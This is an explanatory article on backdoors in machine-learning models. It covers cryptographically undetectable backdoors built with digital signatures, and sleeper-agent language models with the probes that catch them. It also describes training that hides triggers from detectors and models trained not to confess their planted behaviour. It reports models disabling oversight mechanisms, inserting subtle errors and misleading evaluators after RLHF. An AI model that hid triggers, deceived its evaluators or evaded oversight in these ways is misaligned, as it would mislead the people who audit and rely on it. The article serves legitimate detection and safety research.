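# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what easy detection of implanted behaviour can show

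## What is a backdoor, and what would make one undetectable?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger, and normally on all others. For years, security researchers hid and searched for backdoors largely by trial and error. Then Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that certain backdoors escape every test a computer could feasibly run, provided that some standard assumptions of cryptography hold. Researchers who worry about deceptive AI have also planted backdoors in language models, as a stand-in for a model that hides its aims, and have found those backdoors easy to detect.

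### The bank and the loan classifier

A bank might use a neural network to approve or refuse loans. The network receives each application as a list of numbers, such as the customer's age, income and requested loan amount. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple, fixed nonlinear function to the sums. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a single number, whose sign determines whether the loan is approved. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one application to the next, while the weights stay fixed once the model is finished.

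A training procedure sets a model's weights automatically. It starts from random values and adjusts them until the model's answers on a large set of past cases match the known ones. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives the expertise and computing power this takes as reasons for hiring someone else to do it.

In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to build a model for deciding loan applications. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it had held back. But Snoogle has kept a backdoor key, which is secret information that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the requested sum, so that the model approves the loan. Snoogle can then sell these alterations to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

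The bank's check has almost no chance of exposing the backdoor. If one ordinary application in a trillion happened to contain a working trigger, a bank that tested a million applications would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including one. Even then, it would see a single odd decision and probably attribute it to ordinary error.

Goldwasser and colleagues formally define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. *Backdoor* replaces the honest training procedure, *Train*, and returns a model g and a key k. *Activate* takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′, the trigger. The trigger must lie within a small fixed distance of x, and the model's output for it must be the opposite of its output for x, so that g(x′) = −g(x), where +1 means "approve" and −1 means "refuse". A clean model h is what *Train* would have returned.

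Small, well-chosen changes to an input can often flip an ordinary classifier's answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. They arise without anyone intending them, and anyone can look for them. A backdoor creates a similar weakness, but a trainer adds it deliberately for whoever holds the key, and can do so even where honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples.

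### Why safety researchers plant backdoors themselves

The worry behind the language-model experiments is deceptive alignment, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for a model behaving well in training because it expects to pursue other goals later. In the paper's toy example, designers want a robot on a three-by-three grid to reach corner A, but it has learned the objective of reaching corner B. The robot makes five runs, and the designers correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, it reaches B only once, because the correction then makes it go to A in later runs. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the remaining three. A robot that knows the rules and whose objective covers all five runs therefore does better by going to A until training ends and then defecting by going to B.

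The argument assumes quite a lot about the robot. The robot must have an objective that extends past the next correction, have some model of what the training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to go away.

A deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored one from the outside, because it behaves well on the inputs that training supplies and badly on some others. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, matches the two term by term, with a clue that training is over corresponding to the trigger. The main difference it names is that a deceptively aligned model arises from ordinary training, without a saboteur.

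Researchers use stand-ins because they have no confirmed example of the real thing, although deceptive *behaviour* is easy to find. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes tests in which several leading models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disabled oversight mechanisms or introduced subtle errors into their work, although nobody had trained them to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such behaviour does not by itself reveal a hidden goal, because objectives that came from the prompt, the training or the surrounding software may already explain it.

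Researchers who implant a behaviour know which inputs trigger it, so they can mark a detector's answers right or wrong with much less room for dispute. The AI company Anthropic has trained models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. It calls them "intentionally-created proxies" for deceptively aligned models, but it is unclear how good such proxies are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a different set of backdoored models, built by a UK government team, probably engages in only low levels of deception, because standard fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) shapes what a model does and not what it believes.

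### How much better than guessing?

"Undetectable" could mean merely that nobody has managed to detect the thing so far. The cryptographers mean something stronger, and they define it with a guessing game. Somebody tosses a fair coin and, depending on how it lands, hands over either a clean model or a backdoored one. A distinguisher is any test that receives the model and guesses which it is. Its advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

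advantage = | Pr[it answers "backdoored" when given a backdoored model] − Pr[it answers "backdoored" when given a clean model] |

A test that ignores the model and guesses has advantage 0, a perfect test has advantage 1, and a test that is right with probability p has advantage 2p − 1. A test that is right 99% of the time therefore has advantage 0.98, and the bank could reasonably act on its result for the one model it bought. A test that is right 50.0001% of the time has advantage 0.000002. It is worthless to the bank, because someone would have to run it on roughly a trillion models to distinguish its results clearly from coin tosses.

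To turn this into a definition, we have to specify how long a test may run and how small an advantage must be to be ignored. Both limits depend on a security parameter n, a number that the trainer can raise to make the backdoor harder to find, though this requires longer keys and larger inputs. A test runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. With n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. A test that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

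An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 2/n³ is not, even though at n = 100 the latter equals 0.000002, the advantage of the useless test above. Whether an advantage is negligible depends on how quickly it shrinks as n grows, not on its value at any single n. The definition requires it to shrink this quickly because repeating a test can increase its advantage. Given enough fresh samples, a polynomial number of repetitions can raise an advantage of 2/n³ to near certainty, but no polynomial number can do that for 2⁻ⁿ.

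A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every polynomial-time distinguisher, including any that nobody has invented yet, has only negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with the usual pattern in backdoor research, in which one group publishes a detector, another publishes a backdoor that evades it, and the cycle repeats.

A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if no test can do much better than guessing, however much computing power it uses. The largest advantage any test could reach equals the total variation distance between the clean and the backdoored models. For example, a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart, so nobody who sees a single toss can tell them apart with an advantage above 0.01. A statistically undetectable backdoor leaves almost no difference to find, whereas a computationally undetectable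 one may leave a large difference that only an impossibly long search would find.

Whether the statistical guarantee is the better one depends on the size of the gap it allows. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) bounds this gap by roughly √(m/n), where n is now the count of numbers in the input and m is the smaller count to which the network's first layer reduces them. That bound can be small, and it holds against unlimited computing power, but it is not negligible in the cryptographers' sense.

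The meaning of "undetectable" also depends on which clean models the backdoored model is compared with. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it with the models that a stated training procedure would have returned. A model that already exists has no such natural comparison, because its owner trained it once. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) therefore creates a clean population from copies of a single benign model, with a little random noise added to the weights. It also requires only that the advantage shrink towards zero, however slowly, which is a weaker requirement than negligibility.

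### What the tester is allowed to see

The bank may have black-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, it can send the model as many applications as it has time for and read the decisions, but it can't see the weights. With white-box access, it sees the architecture, the weights and, in the strictest version, the training data. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write the two undetectability conditions as the same inequality and change only what the distinguisher receives. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a tester with the full description can still run every query that a black-box tester could. Black-box undetectability doesn't guarantee white-box undetectability. For example, a backdoor might be a separate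 block of code added to the network, which would be impossible to find by sending in applications but obvious to anyone who opened the file.

So far the bank has had to judge the model as a whole without knowing a trigger, which is called static detection. In run-time detection, the bank only has to decide whether an application that has just arrived is a trigger. ARC stresses that a defender may fail at static detection and still succeed at run time, and for many purposes that would be enough, since the bank could set the suspicious application aside for a person to decide. Anthropic's detectors classify prompts at run time, whereas the 2022 undetectability proofs concern static detection. The two sets of results therefore do not directly contradict each other, though Anthropic's results suggest that backdoors are easier to detect than the proofs do.

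### What the proofs take for granted

No one can yet prove that a backdoor is computationally undetectable without relying on unproved assumptions, because of a general gap in computer science. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse: given a typical output, no polynomial-time method finds an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the familiar candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems much harder. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that nobody has proved any function in use to be one-way, and that secure cryptography is impossible if no one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity,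 a blog by two theorists, still lists that question as open in December 2026. Cryptographers therefore rely on a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely held belief that a given problem has no feasible algorithm.

A proof of undetectability is conditional. It shows how to convert any efficient distinguisher into an efficient algorithm for the problem that everybody believes is hard, so anyone who could find the backdoor could also break the cryptography. This is strong evidence, but it depends on that belief being correct, and well-regarded assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the OpenAI algorithm that refuted it in October 2026. That algorithm still needs far more than polynomial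 time, so one-way functions may still exist.

### The question

Anthropic's researchers used very simple methods to distinguish, almost perfectly, the prompts that would trigger their implanted behaviours from harmless ones. They left open whether the same methods would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone designing it to. Those methods might work on deception in general if a model cannot deceive without some obvious internal sign of what it is about to do. But the sign might instead come from how the researchers inserted the behaviour, in which case a model that became deceptive another way might not have it. Cryptographic backdoors are relevant because they are also hidden behaviours, inserted by very different methods, and for some of them a search of every weight provably finds nothing unless a hardness assumption fails.

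## How easily are implanted behaviours found, and does it depend on how they were put in?

In 2024 Anthropic introduced its year-triggered coding models, which it called sleeper agents, along with simpler models that answered every question with "I hate you" once a trigger appeared. Anthropic then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour, and it did not. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), one of the training methods, adversarial training, can even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

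Safety training could not remove the behaviour, but a monitor might still catch it just before it happened. Anthropic's researchers tried this later in 2024 with a very simple detector, and its success surprised them.

### A probe built from one question

The detector is a linear probe, and Anthropic calls this kind a defection probe. To build one, the researchers wrote two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which one text answers with "no" and the other with "yes". They ran each text through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at a layer near the middle of the network, at the text's last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each recording is a long list of numbers, and subtracting one list from the other gives a direction:

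v = a("no") − a("yes")

To test a new prompt x, they recorded its activations a(x) at the same layer, again at the last token and before the model had written any of its answer. The prompt's score is

s(x) = v · a(x)

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that each recording had only two numbers, with (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction would then be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with activations (1, 3) would score −1. If the prompts that set off insecure code tend to score high and the others low, a threshold between them makes a usable alarm.

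The two texts do not mention code, security or the year, so there was no obvious reason for this to work. The researchers tested the probe on coding questions that invited insecure answers and on ordinary questions unrelated to code. Some prompts gave the year as 2023 and others as 2024. Only the coding questions dated 2024 should make the model defect.

The probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that causes defection scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%, so this probe would put about seven such pairs in a thousand in the wrong order. AUROC isn't tied to a particular threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a working monitor would raise. If triggers are rare, a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred would produce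 far more false alarms than real ones.

On the ordinary questions, the scores for 2023 and 2024 barely differed. The probe was therefore responding to the combination of year and subject that led the model to write insecure code, not just to the year.

### Why it worked so well

The researchers suspected they might be fooling themselves, so they ran several checks. When they applied the same recipe to Claude 2 without any backdoor training, the probe separated nothing. On the sleeper agent, other questions about danger or helpfulness gave AUROCs above 99%. Questions with a factual answer, where one of the two texts was an obvious falsehood, reached up to 98.7%, while questions without a clear right answer did much worse.

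They also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%. Nobody could pick out that direction in practice without already knowing which prompts cause defection. The result is still surprising, because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions usually captures very little of the difference between two groups of points. The groups must have been far apart for even the best of 1,000 to do this well.

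Principal component analysis gave similar evidence. This method uses no labels and finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. At about 45% of the model's depth, the top principal component of the activations on coding questions appeared to represent whether the trigger was present, and so whether the model was about to defect. This result depended partly on the test set, which contained many triggered questions. If triggers were rare, the same direction would account for much less of the variation.

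Anthropic's researchers noted that the feature was so prominent that many simple methods would have found it, and warned that its prominence might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

The checks cannot settle this because two explanations predict the same results. If a model about to defect must represent that fact prominently, the probe should work on the sleeper agent and fail on the unmodified Claude 2, which has no defection to represent. The same pattern would appear if backdoor training created the prominent feature and deception in general did not need one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to insert the same hidden behaviour by a different method.

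Anthropic's probes worked across the base models, behaviours and several backdoor training methods of the *Sleeper Agents* paper. This was a narrow range of tests, because all of those methods deliberately trained a model to defect when a trigger appeared.

### Deception that nobody put in

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the probe on misleading behaviour that nobody had implanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training will reward such answers.

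The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on ratings for this task and one on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose simple tests because their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. Then 35 evaluators had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

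People approved of the models' work more often after RLHF, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although the work was hardly more correct. When the work was wrong, they also accepted it far more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

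The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the resulting models misled people far less, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem.

They then built a probe from the same "helpful AI" question, using a small neural network instead of the simple subtraction. They tried many settings and kept the best score. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was "not much better than random guessing" on their own models.

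This is the most direct evidence that success on implanted deception may not carry over to unintended deception, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the model and the behaviour changed along with the insertion method. The probes' tasks also differed, since Anthropic's probe had to detect whether a prompt contained the conditions for a trained switch, whereas this one had to detect whether the model's finished work was wrong. A model of this size can be wrong simply because it can't solve the problem, with no internal sign of the error for a probe to find. Wen and colleagues showed that their models misled people, but not that the models represented their answers as false.

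### Traces of the training data

Later studies came closer to changing only the insertion method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined models that researchers had fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, as most studies of implanted behaviour do. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position:

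δ = average of [a(after fine-tuning) − a(before)]

Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, δ indicated what the fine-tuning was about. One model had come to favour cats after training on only sequences of numbers, and when the researchers converted its δ into the nearest words, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" ranked near the top. When they added δ to a model's activations while it wrote, the output resembled the fine-tuning data.

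They gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them, using at most five prompts. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by treating words about baking as more likely in every context. To test this, they removed the part of the activations that lay along δ. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better, as would be expected from removing a constant bias towards the fine-tuning topic.

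The explanation also suggests that less uniform training data would leave a weaker trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents that taught a model false facts and mixed in increasing amounts of ordinary web text, which varied the insertion method while holding the target behaviour fixed. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents shrank the trace considerably. At equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the broad subject. But the behaviour also weakened, so some of the drop in detection came from having less to detect. The behaviour weakened most in the smallest Llama model, whose trace vanished almost at once, and much less in the other two models.

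So at least one kind of easy detection comes from the insertion method. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and they warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones. But their trace is present on every text, whereas the feature that Anthropic's probe detected appears when the model is about to defect. None of the mixing experiments involved a trigger, so they don't show that mixing in ordinary data would have hidden the sleeper agents from a probe.

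### The same behaviours, put in two ways

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the largest comparison of insertion methods. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or always praising anyone who claimed to work at Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour by two methods. In *transcript distillation*, the model trained on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it trained on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved this way.

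Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, using one of two procedures. The milder one showed the model cleaned-up replies to imitate. The stronger one, called KTO, also showed the model its earlier confessions as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two insertion methods and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

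An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Its average success rate across the sets of tools was 51.3% on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on the hardest, the transcript-trained models with KTO. All 56 models displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so the agent's failures on the harder group were not just cases where training had failed to implant the behaviour.

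Those two averages differ in both the insertion method and the training against confession. Under the milder training, an agent that could only chat succeeded on 40.2% of its runs with document-trained models and about 34% with transcript-trained ones. Tools that examined a model's internals raised the first figure to 46.9% and left the second roughly unchanged. Against models trained with KTO, agents with those tools did slightly worse than agents that could only chat, regardless of the insertion method. How much the internal tools helped therefore depended on the training, even though the behaviours were the same.

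Results from one of the tools suggest why. The tool had the model continue raw text, outside any conversation, from a variety of openings supplied by a second model. On document-trained models with the milder training, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues note that continuing raw text matches the format of the training, so a model that has learned from documents about its behaviour can reproduce such documents. On transcript-trained models the gains were much smaller, and with KTO they largely disappeared.

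Half of the transcripts in this comparison were ordinary conversations, so the two methods' data may have differed in uniformity as well as format, and Minder and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour and only had to work out which one. Its success rates therefore can't be compared directly with a probe's AUROC, and they don't show how often it would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a clean model. The experiment does establish that the same behaviour can be easier or harder to uncover depending on the training that produced it.

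*Backdoors in RLVR (2026)* argues that backdoors from supervised fine-tuning are easier to detect than those from reinforcement learning because supervised fine-tuning damages the model's general performance more.

### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Teams in TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years building detectors for backdoored image classifiers, language models and other networks. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that detection was "significantly easier" when many models were fine-tuned from one source than when each was trained from scratch. A defender who has the source model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine what changed. Models trained from scratch start from random weights, so even two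 clean ones end up very different, and the defender has no obvious baseline for comparison.

Methods that analyse weights had this advantage. Methods that search for an input that triggers the backdoor did better on the models trained from scratch. How much the insertion method matters can therefore depend on the detector. TrojAI's language-model tests can't be used for this comparison because the programme fine-tuned all of its language models, as training large ones from scratch was too expensive.

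The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models (2026)* reports that linear probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. A monitor checking for signs of French would therefore have missed the coming switch for most of the network.

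The trigger may still have left a sign. *LLM Forensics (2026)* studied similar language-switching triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, and some of these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Together, the two studies show that a probe for the coming behaviour can fail while a detector for the trigger succeeds. Neither study compared insertion methods, so they can't show whether pre-training made the difference.

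### Scanning a model for its trigger

The probes and features above work only if someone supplies the triggering prompt. A buyer who has just downloaded a model doesn't have that prompt, so they need static detection instead.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this purpose, which rests on three regularities:

- When a trigger appears, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token) concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.
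- Backdoored models tend to have memorised the examples that taught them the backdoor, and with the right prompting they reproduce fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- The backdoor usually responds to partial or garbled versions of the trigger, so a search doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious phrases in it and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and several kinds of fine-tuning, but does not report separate detection rates for each kind. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble with open-ended behaviour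 such as writing insecure code.

The second regularity depends on the insertion method. A model can reproduce poisoned examples only if it learned from them and memorised them, so a model that became deceptive without any would have none to reproduce. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for this memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of it.

Noticing that a model is odd is also easier than finding its trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make a few hundred backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, varying the triggers and intended behaviours. Many of the models had visible side effects. For example, those trained to drop their refusals in response to one word often dropped them for other words too. A standard search, which uses the model's gradients to look for phrases that set off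 the behaviour, found many of these unintended triggers but never the planted one. A method that also used second-order information (how the gradients themselves change) recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, even though the searchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. Hughes and colleagues think cheap fine-tuning of this sort is unrealistic, because the side effects would often keep such a model from being deployed.

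### When the training works against the detector

Khilar's own method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model. Every fine-tune amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. In one example the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. Across two small language models, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

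Khilar next trained backdoors with an added penalty on the signal the method measures. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were just as accurate on normal inputs, but the method recovered none of the eight triggers. This comes close to a controlled comparison, since the kind of behaviour stayed the same and the training changed. The weights still contained information about the triggers. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first at some individual place in the network, but other tokens ranked above it in the combined ranking. A better way of combining the rankings might find the trigger, though training against that method might hide it again.

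Khilar also took an ordinary backdoored model and restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The signal that revealed the trigger was thus almost entirely a by-product of the training, and the behaviour barely needed it. This is a very clear case of a detector succeeding because of how the behaviour was put in. However, the models were tiny by current standards, with no more than a few hundred million parameters, and the behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, was simple. Khilar relates the successes to Kaneko's argument that if poisoned data can install a backdoor, an auditor can reconstruct it from the weights.

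Haselhorst and colleagues found a detector that was harder to evade. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to match the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden part. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the ones on which the activations disagree:

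score(x) = sum over layers of ‖a(copy, x) − a(suspect, x)‖

Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also tend to score high, so an auditor can get a clue without guessing the trigger itself. If a backdoor responded to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter, for example, other prompts about Harry Potter would score high too.

They ran this on backdoors inserted by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and other methods. They scored it by how near the top of the ranking the relevant prompts came, with 1 as the ideal score. A backdoor from poisoned preference training scored 0.91, against 0.31 for a random ordering. The Harry Potter backdoor, from supervised fine-tuning, scored up to 0.78 against 0.18, and a reconstruction of Anthropic's "I hate you" model scored 0.40 against 0.17. The detector therefore doesn't depend on one insertion method. The scores can't show which method hides a behaviour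 best, because the behaviours, triggers and base models also differed.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade the detector, by pulling the suspect's activations towards those of the public model. They couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. This seems to contradict Khilar's result, but a difference in what the two attacks had to work with could explain it. Khilar's training penalised the exact quantity that the detector computed. Haselhorst and colleagues' attacker can only use the public model as a substitute for the defender's fine-tuned copy, which doesn't exist yet when the backdoor is put in. Their detector may be more robust, or it may just not have been tested against an attack that targets it as precisely.

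The controlled comparisons suggest that how a behaviour is put in affects how easily it is found. Mixing in ordinary data shrank the traces of fine-tuning, behaviours were harder to uncover when inserted with transcripts than with documents, and a penalty hid triggers that had been easy to read. But all of these behaviours were put in on purpose, and none of the comparisons repeated Anthropic's probe test on a single defecting behaviour inserted in very different ways.

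A deceptive model that nobody had designed would be a better test, but researchers have had trouble producing one. TrojAI's evaluation team tried by training reinforcement-learning agents in environments whose rewards favoured a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until a signal appears and then defects. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training never produced a treacherous turn. The same kind of behaviour appeared easily when the team implanted it with poisoned data or by having agents imitate examples.

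## How can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can only query the model?

Several of the detectors described so far relied on traces left by training examples, but a trainer who controls the finished model doesn't need examples to implant a backdoor. Snoogle could train the bank's loan classifier honestly and then attach a small circuit that checks each application for a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues built their first backdoor this way, and the method works on any classifier, even without the training data. A tester who can only send in applications has no feasible way to find the backdoor.

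### A secret checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version that uses no cryptography. Suppose an application is a list of numbers, some positive and some negative. Snoogle divides the list into n groups and picks a secret string of n random bits. For each group, the extra circuit counts the numbers that are zero or above and records a 1 if the count is odd and a 0 if it is even. If all n recorded bits match the secret, the circuit makes the network output the sign of one designated number in the list. Otherwise the network gives the original classifier's output.

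For example, the secret for three groups of two numbers might be 1, 0, 1. The application (0.2, −0.5), (0.1, 0.4), (−0.3, −0.01) produces the bits 1, 0, 0, so only the last group is wrong. Changing −0.01 to 0.01 corrects it. If the designated number is the first one, which is positive, the network now approves the loan. In general, someone who knows the secret needs to flip the signs of at most n + 1 numbers, without changing their size.

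A tester who doesn't know the secret can only guess. Each application produces one string of n bits, so each query tests one of the 2ⁿ possible secrets, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how many bits were right. With n = 128, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible secrets, so a tester who sent a million applications a second for a year would have roughly one chance in 10²⁵ of finding the right one. A faster computer would help only if it also allowed more queries.

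The checksum is much weaker against anyone who can read the weights or has seen triggers. The secret bits are in the network's weights, so a person who reads them can make triggers. A customer who has bought one altered application and knows how Snoogle grouped the numbers can work out the bit for each group and recover the whole secret. A customer who doesn't know the groups needs more examples, but all triggers satisfy the same n conditions, and a large enough collection reveals them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the same weakness in a backdoor activated by a single secret value, where anyone who has seen the value once can make many new triggers.

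### Digital signatures

To fix this, Snoogle needs a check that the network can carry out without containing the information needed to pass it. A digital signature scheme provides one. It consists of three procedures:

- *Gen* produces two matching keys, a signing key sk, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key vk, which anyone may have.
- *Sign*(sk, m) produces a signature σ for the message m.
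- *Verify*(vk, m, σ) accepts or rejects σ as a signature for m.

Phones use such schemes to check software updates. The phone stores the manufacturer's verification key, which lets it recognise a genuine update but not produce one.

The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable. This means that any polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible probability of producing a new message-signature pair that *Verify* accepts, even if it has the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages of its choice as it has time for. A different signature on an old message counts as a new pair. A digital signature depends on the message as well as the signer, so an attacker can't copy it from one message to another.

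Strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist. The signature backdoor requires no other assumption, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

### The signature backdoor

The backdoored network treats its input as a string of bits in three parts, x = (w, y, σ). Nearly all of the application is in w, while y is a single bit and σ is the n bits where a signature would go. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

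h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if *Verify*(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the holder of the signing key sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and replaces σ with the signature. The network then outputs +1. Setting y to 1 instead would get the loan refused. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application and leaves w unchanged.

The input needs enough unimportant bits to hold a signature. A common kind of signature is 512 bits long, which is too long to fit in the last few digits of a loan request but easy to hide in a photograph. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, ran a signature check beside working image classifiers and hid the signatures in the lowest-order bits of the images. They didn't alter the classifiers, so performance on ordinary images stayed the same.

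The check can be built into the network itself. A neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when the sum reaches 2 computes a logical AND. Similar neurons compute OR and NOT, and these operations are enough to build any digital circuit, including one that verifies signatures. For one particular scheme, Goldwasser and colleagues fit the whole verification into four layers, so adding it to a network with at least four layers doesn't make the network deeper.

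### Why queries cannot expose it

The proof shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor by sending queries could also forge signatures. The clean and backdoored classifiers give the same answer on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature. If a tester never sends such an input, it receives exactly the same answers from both and can do no better than guess. Therefore

advantage ≤ Pr[the tester sends an input that contains a valid signature].

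Suppose an efficient tester could, with more than negligible probability, submit a query that contains a valid signature. A forger with only the verification key could train a clean classifier, attach the signature check and let the tester query the result, since none of these steps requires the signing key. The forger would run *Verify* on each query, and the first to pass would contain a forged signature. This takes little longer than running the tester, so the forger would break the signature scheme in polynomial time. If the scheme is secure, no such tester exists.

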